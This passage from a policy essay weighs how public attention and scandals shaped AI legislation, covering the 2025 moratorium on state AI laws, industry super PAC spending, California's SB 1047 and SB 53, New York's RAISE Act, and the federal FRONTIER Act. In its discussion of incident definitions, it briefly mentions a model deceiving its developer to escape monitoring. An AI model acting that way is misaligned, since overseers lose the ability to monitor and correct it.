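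AI safety already has public support for regulation, so the more relevant question is whether a scandal raises salience. Culpepper, Lee and Shandler measured the effect of a scandal on both support and salience in *In the Metaverse, Politicians Can Hear You Scream* (2026). In 2023 they gave people in France, Germany, Britain and the United States either a neutral business story or an article about Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained private data on as many as 87 million Facebook users. A total of 3,986 people completed the study.

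The article raised support for regulating technology companies in all four countries, with the largest effect in the United States (0.32 points on a five-point scale) and the smallest in Britain (0.10). People on the left and right reacted about equally. Among centrists and conservatives who read it, strong support for regulation rose from 36% before the experiment to 50% afterwards. The effect on salience was larger, at 0.44 points overall and about 0.55 in the United States and France. Readers also became much angrier, and in the researchers' statistical analysis, that anger accounted for nearly all of the other changes.

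This is the best experimental evidence for the public route, but its measure tends to overstate salience. Culpepper and colleagues asked how important the regulation of technology companies was to people personally. Like the ratings in the 2026 exit poll, the answers cannot show whether the issue would decide anyone's vote. Participants had also just read the article. The researchers acknowledge that its mention of Facebook escaping legal liability may have caused some of the anger.

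They also asked whether people intended to sign petitions, contact representatives or join protests about technology companies. Intentions rose clearly in Germany and the United States but not in France or Britain. Intending to write to a representative is much easier than writing to one, so the effect on behaviour was presumably smaller.

### Goldman Sachs and the Dodd-Frank Act

The experiments only measure effects on readers. To find out whether anger at a company can change a law, Culpepper and Lee rely on cases, mainly the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which rewrote the rules for American finance after the 2008 crash.

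*Investigating the Financial Crisis* (Bean, 2016) describes an inquiry by the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, where Elise Bean was staff director under the chairman, Senator Carl Levin. The inquiry began in November 2008 and was conducted out of public view for most of the next 17 months. The staff kept their findings confidential, shared the work with the Republican side, and learned about mortgage securities from outside experts. Goldman Sachs produced few documents until Levin ordered the staff to question its chief executive, Lloyd Blankfein, under oath. After that it sent far more, and the subcommittee's whole collection grew to tens of millions of pages.

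The staff found deals in those documents that they could explain to the public. Goldman had created an investment called Hudson, a bet on whether a set of mortgage assets would gain or lose value. It advised clients to bet on a gain, then took the entire other side itself and made $1.7 billion when the assets fell. An executive called another of these investments a "shitty deal" in an internal email while the bank was still selling it.

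Levin questioned Goldman's executives for much of an eleven-hour hearing on 27 April 2010, and repeated the phrase so often that offended viewers telephoned his office. More than 70 reporters had come to the briefing the day before. Republicans had been filibustering to stop the Senate from taking up the reform bill. The filibuster ended the day after the hearing, and the bill became law within three months. According to Culpepper, the Republicans disliked the bill as much as ever but did not want to defend Goldman Sachs on television.

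Public attention seems to have affected the Act's contents too. Levin and Senator Jeff Merkley added the Volcker Rule, which limits banks' trading for their own profit. The Act also abolished the Office of Thrift Supervision, a regulator that had tolerated years of reckless lending at Washington Mutual, the largest American bank ever to fail.

The case includes every step of the theory. The public was already angry about the bailouts, the hearing gave that anger a target, everybody saw it at once, and Levin had proposals ready. It is harder to say how much the hearing changed. Bean helped to run the investigation, so she is not a neutral judge, though she claims only that the hearings "helped" to break the filibuster. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, had sued Goldman for fraud eleven days earlier. Reform was already before the Senate because of a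 crisis in which millions of people had lost their jobs. The Republicans might well have ended the filibuster a few weeks later without the hearing. The timing supports the view that intense attention can get a bill past one particular obstacle when the bill already exists and only a minority is blocking it.

This kind of salience differs from a high ranking in a poll. Few senators can have expected voters to still be discussing Hudson in November, but they had to take a visible position that week, with cameras outside the room, and one of the positions was embarrassing. AI could rank near the bottom of voters' priorities all year and still be politically dangerous for a senator for three days. Advocates would need a bill at the right stage on those days, which depends partly on luck and partly on years of preparation.

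### Food, privacy and timing

Culpepper told Gultasli in *Populism Is Democracy's Way of the People Telling Elites to 'Listen Harder'* that members of Congress proposed around 200 laws to improve food hygiene between 1880 and 1900, and that the meatpackers were powerful enough to defeat all of them. In 1906 Upton Sinclair published *The Jungle*, a novel about Chicago's slaughterhouses, and federal food regulation followed. Readers' disgust may not have been the only cause. European countries were refusing American meat because it was produced in unsanitary conditions, so the packers also had something to gain from inspections that foreign buyers would trust.

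The Cambridge Analytica scandal of 2018 had very different effects in different places. In California, a property developer named Alastair Mactaggart was trying to put a privacy law to a public vote. After the scandal broke, legislators concluded that he would win, and they passed a law themselves because they could amend it later. Technology companies immediately tried to weaken it. In 2020 Mactaggart put a new measure to voters, one that future legislators could strengthen but not weaken, and about 56% approved it. The companies then promoted milder laws in other states. According to Culpepper, Amazon wrote the one that Virginia adopted.

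The European Union used the same scandal to help pass two large laws on digital markets and online safety. Congress questioned Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, but passed no privacy law. California, the European Union and Congress were all responding to the same revelation, so outrage alone cannot explain why their results differed. California had a ballot procedure and a man who had drafted a privacy measure, and the European Union had a competition commissioner who had been fighting technology companies for years.

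### Objections to the theory

Culpepper and Lee chose cases in which a scandal had already become famous, and most of those described above led to a law. Many other scandals lead to no change in policy. The book does discuss failures, including ExxonMobil's knowledge of climate change and the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, where Americans divided along party lines. But Lee conceded to Grossmann that if someone pooled every scandal, the effect on policy "might not be that big" or that positive. Lee describes the book as a study of what is possible rather than what is probable, but an advocate deciding how to spend next year's budget needs to know how likely a scandal is to change policy.

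The gains also erode over time. Smaller banks were exempt from parts of Dodd-Frank from the start, because the bill could not have passed otherwise. In 2018 Congress and President Trump exempted more banks, including Silicon Valley Bank, which collapsed in 2023. Culpepper expects gains to erode this way after any scandal, and told Gultasli that scandals are "temporary punctuations" in a system that business dominates.

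How much this matters for frontier AI depends on the rule and on timing. Eight years of incident reports would be valuable even if Congress then abolished the requirement, because regulators would have learned from them. A licensing system would have achieved very little if companies made it ineffective just before the first really dangerous model. Mactaggart's one-way clause is a partial answer, but it relied on California's system of direct votes, and there is no such system for federal law.

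Companies can also win policy fights that attract public attention. Swiss business groups defeated a proposal to tax inheritances by warning that it would drive away investment and hurt family firms. German banks also campaigned publicly and got looser rules on capital, a bank's financial cushion against losses. In the study that Morgan and Ibsen cite, the banks succeeded by persuading other businesses and unions that strict rules would reduce lending to small companies. Both campaigns drew on what political scientists call structural power. Governments need companies to keep investing, so a threat to stop investing influences even voters who dislike the companies.

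AI developers have a good deal of structural power because they spend so much on data centres and chips. But they are less well placed to warn that regulation will destroy jobs, because some of their chief executives have said their products may cause mass unemployment.

The theory also assumes that people receive roughly the same news. Culpepper wrote in 2021 that salience restrains business only under that condition, and that partisan outlets increasingly cover different stories. A scandal does not create common knowledge if half the country never hears about it, or hears about it as an attack on its own side. Company scandals are more likely than political ones to create common knowledge, because most voters do not associate a bank or a search engine with a party. That advantage will shrink if AI executives become closely tied to one party.

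Industry money may be less powerful than campaigners suppose. Frank Baumgartner and colleagues followed 98 issues in Washington for *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009) and found that a side's resources were only weakly related to whether it got what it wanted. If that holds for AI, public attention has less industry influence to counteract than advocates think. But the same research found that existing policy usually survives, regardless of who is spending. That favours companies that want no federal law on frontier models, though a scandal is supposed to help break this kind of stalemate.

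### AI money in the 2026 elections

The 2026 elections were a rough test of the theory. Leading the Future, the industry's super PAC network, faced a smaller rival, Public First, which backs candidates who favour AI safeguards and received $20 million from the AI developer Anthropic. Spending on the contest reached about $50.7 million in the primaries and then fell.

The best-known target was Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member who had sponsored the RAISE Act, a state law on frontier model safety. Leading the Future campaigned against him when he ran for Congress in a Democratic primary in Manhattan, and he lost.

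Bores was about as closely identified with AI regulation as any candidate in the country, and the industry's side won the public fight over him. On a simple reading, his loss counts against the public route, but the effect of the industry's money can't be determined from one primary. Candidates lose crowded primaries for many reasons, and nobody knows how he would have done without the advertising.

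The content of the ads is more informative than the result. Ads from groups funded by the AI industry tended to avoid mentioning AI. One explanation is that the industry knew its position was unpopular and did not want voters to think about it, which is what Schattschneider would expect of the side that benefits when few people are paying attention. The other is that campaign consultants saw from the polls that few voters considered AI their top issue, and chose subjects that would change votes. Both are probably true. Under either explanation, the ads are evidence that AI companies did not expect to win an open argument about AI and did not need to have one.

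In Culpepper's account of quiet politics, companies lose influence over an issue when voters start to care about it. But a super PAC can punish a politician for a position on AI by running attack ads about something else, so voters may never learn that AI was the reason. Culpepper's account explains little about this tactic. Making AI more salient would help only if voters also found out who had paid for the ads and why.

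The pullback after the primaries is harder to interpret. The groups may have decided that their money was starting to embarrass the candidates who received it. But outside money also has the most effect in primaries, because few people vote in them and many districts are safe for one party. A network that wanted to gain allies in Congress at the lowest cost would have spent heavily in the spring and summer and then stopped, whatever the public thought of AI.

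Much of the spending's effect may be on politicians who were not on the ballot. A state legislator considering a safety bill could be deterred just by knowing that Bores sponsored one, that a very rich network spent against him, and that he lost, even without proof that the money beat him. The legislator also knows that every colleague has noticed the same thing, and this kind of common knowledge can help companies as well as hurt them.

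The industry was divided, however. Anthropic funded the side that wanted more rules, and Culpepper thinks division is one of the things that weaken business when an issue becomes public. But Anthropic had supported some regulation well before the primaries, so public attention probably did not cause the split. Advocates of the quiet route can treat the split as evidence that at least one large developer may be willing to negotiate.

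## Stopping a law: the state-law moratorium

On 1 July 2025, senators voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from President Trump's budget bill. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) reports that passing it had been the top priority of companies including Microsoft and Meta. Supporters of the public route can cite this vote, though stopping a law is much easier than passing one.

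### Why blocking is easier

Suppose a bill has to get through five stages and has an 80% chance at each. Its chance of becoming law is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Opponents who cut the odds at one stage to 20% bring the total down to 8%. Supporters who make one stage a certainty raise it only to 41%. Real stages aren't independent, since members who dislike a bill in committee usually have allies on the floor, but opponents still have the advantage of choosing which stage to contest.

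Public anger is better suited to blocking a law than to writing one because it conveys little detail. A senator who gets many calls opposing a provision can vote to remove it. If the callers want AI regulated, the senator still has to work out how, and the callers may disagree about that.

A blocking coalition doesn't have to settle such disagreements. Leicht, in *A Preemption Deal Worth Making*, points out that nobody who cared about any of AI's harms wanted broad pre-emption with nothing in return, so campaigners could rally all the concerned groups against it. Amba Kak, co-director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, said much the same in the institute's *Why the AI moratorium's defeat may signal a new political era*: "It's easy for all of us to agree on what we don't want."

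Because the members of such a coalition want different things, the other side can break it up by offering concessions to one member at a time. This nearly worked in June 2025.

### How the ban reached the Senate

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a right-leaning think tank, proposed the ban in 2024. Senator Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, took it up in May 2025, and House Republicans put it into a 940-page package of tax and spending cuts.

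Putting the ban in a budget bill was clever, because such bills are exempt from the Senate's 60-vote requirement. It also shifted the burden to the ban's opponents, who had to win a vote to remove it from a bill that Republicans were determined to pass by 4 July.

Few people noticed the moratorium at first. Common Sense Media (2025), a children's advocacy group, led 77 organisations in a letter of protest the day before the House voted on the bill. But Woolf reports in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* that opposition only really picked up after the House had passed it. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican congresswoman who had voted for the bill, admitted on 3 June that she hadn't known the moratorium was in it, and threatened to vote against the final version.

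State officials had the most direct reason to object, since they stood to lose their powers. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, told Woolf that her legislature had just passed a law protecting children from AI and would not meet again for two years. Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now* reports that the opponents included legislators from all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors.

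Other opponents were concerned about particular laws or harms. Nashville's music industry wanted to save Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which restricts AI imitations of a performer's voice. Megan Garcia, who says a chatbot pushed her 14-year-old son to kill himself, wrote to Congress on behalf of bereaved parents. The Associated Press's *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025) reports that many conservatives distrusted technology companies because they believed social media firms had silenced them during the pandemic.

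Catastrophic risk played a small part in the moratorium debate. Two groups that campaign for AI safeguards, Encode AI and Americans for Responsible Innovation, signed a joint letter with Common Sense Media, but they appealed to senators on behalf of families, children and creators. Greene probably came closest to the frontier safety argument when she wrote that nobody knew what AI would be able to do in ten years.

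Senate rules keep non-budget matters out of budget bills, so Cruz then rewrote the ban as a condition on federal grants for AI and broadband. This was a mistake because it gave senators from rural states a second reason to worry. According to Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025), campaigners quickly warned that states which regulated AI could lose their share of $42 billion in broadband money, not just of the $500 million meant for AI.

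### The last day

Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee had been the loudest Republican critic of the ban in the Senate. Over the final weekend Cruz offered her a compromise that cut the ban to five years and exempted some laws on child safety and performers' voices. She accepted. Even under the exemptions, states could not enforce rules that placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems.

Nguyen reconstructs what happened next in *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium*. At 8 a.m. on Monday 30 June, the conservative lawyer Mike Davis phoned Steve Bannon, Trump's former adviser, and asked for the first hour of his show, *War Room*. Davis spent it attacking the compromise as "AI amnesty" and urging viewers to call their senators. Bannon then told Blackburn that his audience would back her if she withdrew. At about 6 p.m. he announced on air that she had done so. She confirmed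 it at 8 p.m. and an hour later filed an amendment with the Democrat Maria Cantwell to remove the ban altogether.

Republicans held 53 seats. Josh Hawley and Rand Paul already opposed the ban, so Blackburn's switch left the Senate split 50 to 50, and Susan Collins of Maine then provided the 51st vote against it. Woolf also lists Ron Johnson of Wisconsin among the rebels, which would make 52. The other Republicans waited for Trump, who was rumoured to be preparing a statement in favour of the ban for 1 a.m. Davis had been urging the White House to keep quiet, and no statement came. At about 4 a.m. the remaining Republicans gave up. Even Cruz voted to remove his own provision, and only Thom Tillis, who had just announced his retirement, voted to keep it.

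The 99 to 1 vote is therefore a poor guide to what senators thought of the moratorium. Four or five Republicans decided the outcome, and nearly fifty more joined them once the moratorium was certain to fail and voting for it would have gained them nothing.

### Whether the public did it

Republican staff and technology lobbyists told Nguyen that the reversal was entirely due to Bannon and Davis. Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, agreed with the two men's account. Davis claimed that 3,000 people had contacted their senators 9,000 times. Spread evenly over the Republican senators, that is about 170 contacts each. A Senate office would notice that many, though the people making contact were a tiny share of the electorate. Campaigners also collected signatures, and Common Sense Media's *More than 60,000 Americans Urge the U.S. Senate to Let States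 Enforce* describes one petition.

Polls mostly showed opposition to the moratorium, but they measured support, not salience. Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* (2025) found that 59% of voters opposed it, with Republicans against it by 50% to 31%. The Institute for Family Studies' *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin* (2025) reported a June survey in which 55% were against, 18% were in favour and 27% were unsure. An industry poll, TechNet's *National AI Attitudes Survey* (2025), found that 71% preferred a single national AI policy to 50 state policies, rising to 76% after questions about competition with China and the burden on small companies. The Senate, however, was voting on whether to suspend state policies without a national policy to replace them.

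Few voters probably knew the fight was happening. In Morning Consult's *The GOP's Big Beautiful Bill Act Is Almost Law* (2025), a survey from the last weekend of June, only 38% of voters had heard "a lot" about the bill. About a quarter had heard a lot about ending taxes on tips, which Trump had campaigned on, and 17% about higher costs for some Medicaid patients. Voters are unlikely to have heard more about a clause on state AI laws.

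The rival explanation is that organised state officials and a handful of senators were enough to stop the moratorium. According to Axios' *What the AI pause collapse signals for tech policy* (2025), Blackburn's main motives were her support for Tennessee's AI laws and her long campaign for children's online safety, both of which predated Bannon's broadcast. Her office disputes that Bannon talked her out of the deal. Even without polling, a Republican senator could see the risk in defying most of the party's governors.

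This explains why the ban was in trouble by late June, but it explains the final day less well. The governors had already sent their letter when Blackburn accepted the compromise, and on Monday morning the ban seemed to have the votes. The new factor that day was calls from a very engaged part of the Republican base, which had heard about the deal. Blackburn may have had her own doubts about the wording, as she said afterwards, but the calls would have made it safer for her to act on those doubts.

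So attention probably did matter, but it came from a few thousand committed people whom senators could not easily ignore. The general public was mostly unaware of the proposal, and AI was still far from a mass political issue. Public opinion helped indirectly, because no senator could claim that voters were demanding the ban.

Leicht argues in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* that this support counted because it looked spontaneous. Much of it was organised. MacKenzie, in *Coalition Petition Effort Opposes State AI Law Preemption*, describes non-profits gathering 25,000 petitions in two weeks, and Davis asked for the phone calls on air. But governors, musicians and *War Room* viewers all plainly had their own reasons to object, so it would have been hard to dismiss them as a front for AI safety donors. If Leicht is right, a paid campaign to produce the same reaction would have less influence.

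Defeating the moratorium also hurt efforts to pass legislation. Blackburn was the lead Republican sponsor of the Kids Online Safety Act, and walking away from a deal with Cruz damaged her standing with him when he chaired the committee handling the bill. One industry lobbyist told Axios that this had halted whatever momentum the bill had left. The lobbyist had an interest in saying so, but sources in both parties were also frustrated.

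### The second attempt and the executive order

In November 2025, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise looked into adding pre-emption to the annual defence bill, another measure Congress was sure to pass. Leading the Future committed $10 million to a three-week campaign for pre-emption. The old coalition regrouped at once, and one member called the proposal "politically-toxic" in The Tech Oversight Project's *Zombie AI Preemption Resurrects Despite Near-Universal Opposition* (2025). A new survey in the Institute for Family Studies' *New Poll Shows Americans Overwhelmingly Oppose Federal Preemption of State AI Regulations* found 57% opposed and 19% in favour, almost the same as in June.

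The attempt failed in December. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* attributes the defeat to a broad coalition united against a blanket ban without a strong federal alternative. Leicht (2026), in *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, argues that a single influential legislator can easily block a provision like this. The two accounts are compatible, but Leicht's gives the public a smaller role in the defeat.

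Trump then bypassed Congress with an executive order in December 2025. The order told the Justice Department and other agencies to challenge "onerous" state AI laws, and told the Commerce Department to restrict some broadband money for states that had them, according to *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026). Trump's adviser David Sacks said the administration would leave child-safety laws alone, which was another attempt to draw away part of the coalition.

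Bannon and governors of both parties objected, but the president could issue the executive order alone, so they had no vote in which to defeat it. But the order is much weaker than a law. It cannot cancel a state statute by itself, and several critics expected the courts to reject it. Public opposition had prevented pre-emption by law, which left the White House with this weaker option.

By 2026 supporters of pre-emption were asking Congress for less. The bipartisan draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June would have overridden state laws on how developers build AI models, but not state rules on how people use them. The override would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed it, and the draft also included federal safety rules. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that even this limited pre-emption drew more opposition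 than any other part of the draft. By early December, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), none of the three major proposals in Congress to regulate frontier AI would override stronger state laws. The midterms, which gave Democrats both chambers, presumably contributed to that last change.

Blocking the moratorium preserved states' powers, which allowed California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act to become law later in 2025. Frontier developers now face rules that the ten-year ban would have made unenforceable or very expensive for those states.

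### Data centres on the ballot

In November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres and favoured new limits or requirements in 40 of them, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people. Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reports that citizens had initiated more than half of the measures. It also quotes an activist group's claim that the industry and its allies outspent local campaigns by about 100 to 1. Even if the true ratio was much lower, spending did not determine the results.

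The results were less drastic than they sound, because many measures apply only to facilities above a certain size, typically 25 megawatts, or last only a limited time, such as 180 days. The text of the New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) identifies at least six outright bans, which doesn't support the headline. Ohio accounted for 21 of the successful measures (Cato Institute, 2026). Campaigners also tend to force votes where they expect to win, so the 40-out-of-41 result is weak evidence of how a randomly chosen town would vote.

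These measures are technically new laws, but they belong with blocking because they mostly prohibit something and because opponents have very few chances to stop a local referendum. The same demand did worse where opponents had more chances to stop it. Maine's legislature approved a statewide data-centre moratorium for facilities above 20 megawatts, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it in April 2026, as the Rockefeller Institute of Government's *Updates on the Cloud* (2026) reports. In Ohio, where local measures did so well, campaigners for a statewide ban needed 413,487 valid signatures by July and did not get onto the ballot.

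Winning the vote also doesn't necessarily stop construction. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* reports that more than 300 local bans had delayed only three developments, totalling 2.3 gigawatts, while the industry expected to bring 38 gigawatts online by 2027. State law often protects projects that already have approval. National Law Review tells investors that existing data centres may earn higher rents because the new limits will make it harder for competitors to build.

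### Blocking safety laws

A federal safety law would be easy to stop for the same reasons the state-law moratorium was. Its opponents, too, could unite against it without agreeing on anything else. Leicht recalls in *The Night Before Preemption* that an "unlikely heterogeneous opposition" formed against SB 1047, the California safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024.

A federal safety law that overrides state laws could face some of the same opponents as the moratorium. The Republican governors wrote in 2025 that they could not support a provision that took away states' powers to protect their citizens, and that objection applies equally to such a law. But if the law leaves state rules in place, companies lose the main thing they wanted from Congress and have more reason to fight it.

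The public also agrees less as the question becomes more specific. In a December 2025 Fox News poll reported by Balara (2025), eight in ten voters wanted a careful approach to developing AI, but they were divided over who should regulate it. Without opposing caution, opponents of a safety bill could argue that the wrong level of government was in charge, or that the rules would help China, which worried 70% of voters in TechNet's poll.

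During the defence-bill fight, Leicht wrote that stalling would block what the industry wanted but do much less to win the narrow measures safety advocates wanted. He suggested they consider accepting even a deal that required large concessions over another delay. They held out, and a year later they had kept the state laws but still had no federal one.

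## Passing a law: whether public attention helped

By early December 2026, California, New York and Illinois had frontier safety laws, but no federal bill had become law. Members of Congress had written a series of increasingly strict drafts since June, while the public was paying far more attention to AI than it had two years earlier. The state record gives reason to doubt that this attention produced the drafts, because the state bill that people fought over most loudly failed.

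### Attention to AI and attention to a bill

Suppose people at every town hall ask their congresswoman what she is doing about AI. She can satisfy most of them by co-sponsoring almost any bill with AI in its title, and few will check what happens to it. But if forty people in her district know that a committee is about to remove the audit requirement from a particular bill, she has to explain where she stands on audits.

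When the public pays attention to AI in general, politicians benefit from introducing bills, which is easy for them to do. Attention to a particular bill has more effect on whether it advances and which provisions survive, though that attention can also come from opponents. By the autumn of 2026, most voters had views on data centres, but very few are likely to have heard of the FRONTIER Act.

| Bill | Attention to the bill itself | Who negotiated it | Result by 5 December 2026 | What changed on the way |
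|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Very high among technologists and politicians | Senator Scott Wiener and allies, with companies lobbying for changes | Governor vetoed it in 2024 | Lost a new state agency and some powers to sue |
| California SB 53 | Much lower | Wiener, following a report by experts the governor had chosen | Law since 2025 | Lost outside audits |
| New York RAISE Act | Moderate, much of it aimed at the sponsor | Legislators, then the governor's office | Law since 2025, effective January 2027 | Lost its ban on releasing dangerous models, and 90% of the maximum fines |
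| Illinois SB 315 | Apparently low outside the state | State legislators, with two earlier laws to copy | Law, with audits from 2028 | Has the audits that California dropped |
| Great American AI Act draft | Mostly lobbyists and advocates, over pre-emption | Representatives Obernolte and Trahan | Sponsors split it up | Frontier rules became the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act | Some, after the Hugging Face intrusion | The same pair, with comments from outside groups | In committee | Pre-emption narrowed twice |
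| SAFE AI Act | Little so far | Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy | Discussion draft | Nothing yet |
| MONITOR Act | Little so far | Senator Schiff | Announced 3 December | Nothing yet |

Counting how many of the eight bills passed reveals little because there are so few, especially since they differ in strength, date and place. The changes made to each bill, and when they happened, are more informative.

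### A loud veto and a quieter law

SB 1047 would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, hire outside auditors every year and be able to shut a model down completely. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. The state attorney general could have sued them if their technology hurt people.

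Myrow's *California could be the first state to require standards for powerful AI*, an NPR report from 2024, described a year-long "pitched battle" over the California bill. Elon Musk defended it. Andrew Ng, a Stanford professor and former Google executive, said it would generate lawyers' fees without making AI safer, and Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, called it well intentioned but ill informed.

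This was a fight among well-known people, and probably few Californians outside the industry could have described the bill. Schattschneider advises a losing side to draw in bystanders, which assumes that most of them will take its side. In California, the people who joined included some of the state's most influential Democrats, several of whom opposed the bill.

The legislature passed the bill anyway. Wiener had already given up a proposed new state agency and much of the attorney general's power to sue before any harm occurred, largely at Anthropic's request. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, whether or not they were used for anything risky, and so could give the public a false sense of security.

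Newsom objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest models. A year after vetoing it, he signed SB 53, which also covers only the largest models, so his stated objection can't have been the whole reason for the veto.

When he vetoed the bill, Newsom announced that he would work with experts on a better approach. Three of them led a working group: the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at Berkeley. The group's final report in June 2025 recommended greater transparency, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. Wiener had introduced SB 53 that January as a much smaller bill, and expanded it to follow the group's work.

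SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The law protects employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risks. An earlier version required independent audits, but legislators removed that requirement before the final vote.

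Supporters of the quiet route can point to the working group, which gave Newsom a proposal he could call his own. SB 53 drew less public attention than SB 1047, but it also required much less of companies and was the second attempt, so it is hard to tell how much the lower attention helped.

SB 53's weaker requirements probably mattered most to its passage. A developer that already had a safety policy could comply mainly by publishing the policy and following it. SB 1047 would have subjected the same developer to audits, a shutdown requirement and possible lawsuits over what it released. If Wiener had reintroduced SB 1047 in full without publicity, the companies would still have lobbied against it.

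The fight over SB 1047 probably helped too. Newsom set up the working group in response to a bill that had reached his desk, and companies had more reason to accept a disclosure law after seeing what the legislature was willing to pass if they refused to negotiate. California might have convened experts without SB 1047, but the governor would probably have had little reason to act quickly on their advice.

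Newsom also signed SB 53 three months after the Senate voted down the state-law moratorium, so he may have wanted to show that states could use their powers sensibly. If so, attention to the moratorium fight contributed to his decision. The lack of attention to SB 53 itself is therefore the weakest explanation for its passage, although the expert group may have been necessary to find terms that Newsom would sign.

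California still has to decide much about how the law will work. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie report that Cuéllar helped write, that the state's choices will affect AI governance elsewhere in the country and abroad.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act reached a similar outcome through a different process. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul then used a New York practice called a chapter amendment, in which the governor signs a bill after legislative leaders agree to pass a second bill changing it.

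Hochul's changes removed the release ban, cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million, and replaced much of the text with language close to SB 53's. She kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, much shorter than California's, and added an oversight office inside the state's financial regulator.

The industry's super PAC network named the Act's sponsor, Alex Bores, as a target a month before Hochul signed it in December 2025. The threat was aimed more at legislators than at the governor, and it did not stop the bill. New York had no equivalent of California's working group but passed a similar law. This fits the view that the limit on what a governor would impose on AI companies in 2025 mattered more than the route a bill took. However, Hochul may have simply copied California, which would make New York weaker evidence than an independent case.

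Illinois then went past that limit by requiring annual independent audits of developers' compliance from 2028, according to Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the three state laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Tam adds that Connecticut has a narrower law on whistleblowers and internal reporting.

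A compliance audit checks whether a company follows its own framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass. The Illinois bill still includes the audit requirement that California had dropped, and it seems to have become law with less of a fight than SB 1047 faced. Developers had already published frameworks for California, so paying someone to check them was a smaller step, and Illinois legislators could see that the earlier laws had not driven the industry away. Public attention to AI in general had also grown, so these precedents don't fully explain why the bill passed more easily.

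### How the FRONTIER Act came about

Federal negotiations began in private. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had spent months looking for a Democrat to support a bill pre-empting state AI laws. LawAI, a legal research group, recounts that Lori Trahan of Massachusetts agreed after intense negotiation. Trahan wrote that she was motivated by the announcement of Mythos, an Anthropic model with exceptional hacking abilities. This is the kind of awareness among policymakers that Leicht hoped for, and it didn't require any change in what voters cared about.

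On 4 June 2026 the pair released the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft whose pre-emption clause met a lot of opposition. The draft also has sections on transparency, outside verification and whistleblowers (Rep. Lori Trahan's office, *The Great American AI Act*, 2026). Many observers thought it would not pass the House because some companies and members of Congress opposed it (ArentFox Schiff, *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*).

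The sponsors spent seven weeks revising the frontier sections in response to comments, according to a press release carried by Capitol Releases. They introduced the result on 23 July as the FRONTIER Act, which limited pre-emption to transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. The bill omitted the draft's whistleblower section, though the sponsors had moved many other parts of the draft to separate bills.

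Some of the definitions also changed. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison by the Future of Privacy Forum, found that the June draft covered only developers with revenue above $50 million. The draft also left out incidents in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, which the state laws include. The FRONTIER Act included these incidents and applied its basic duties to smaller developers, but it limited "catastrophic risk" to harm from a single incident, which the June draft had not done.

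Rep. Lori Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains how the Act sorts developers into tiers:

- Any developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations publishes a report on each new model and reports critical safety incidents to a new official in the Commerce Department.
- A large developer, with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, also publishes and follows a safety framework, and pays for a yearly compliance audit.
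- A very large developer, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, also hires a licensed independent verification organisation, which judges whether its precautions are adequate.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines precautions as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering both the probability and the size of each. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. It leaves verifiers to decide how to weigh a small chance of such harm against benefits like faster drug research.

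If a verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the case to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend work on the model for up to 45 days under a provisional order and 90 days under a final one, renewable only with new findings. Defying an order could cost a developer $10 million per violation per day. No other federal body could restrict a model on those grounds, which also gives companies some protection.

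### The Hugging Face intrusion

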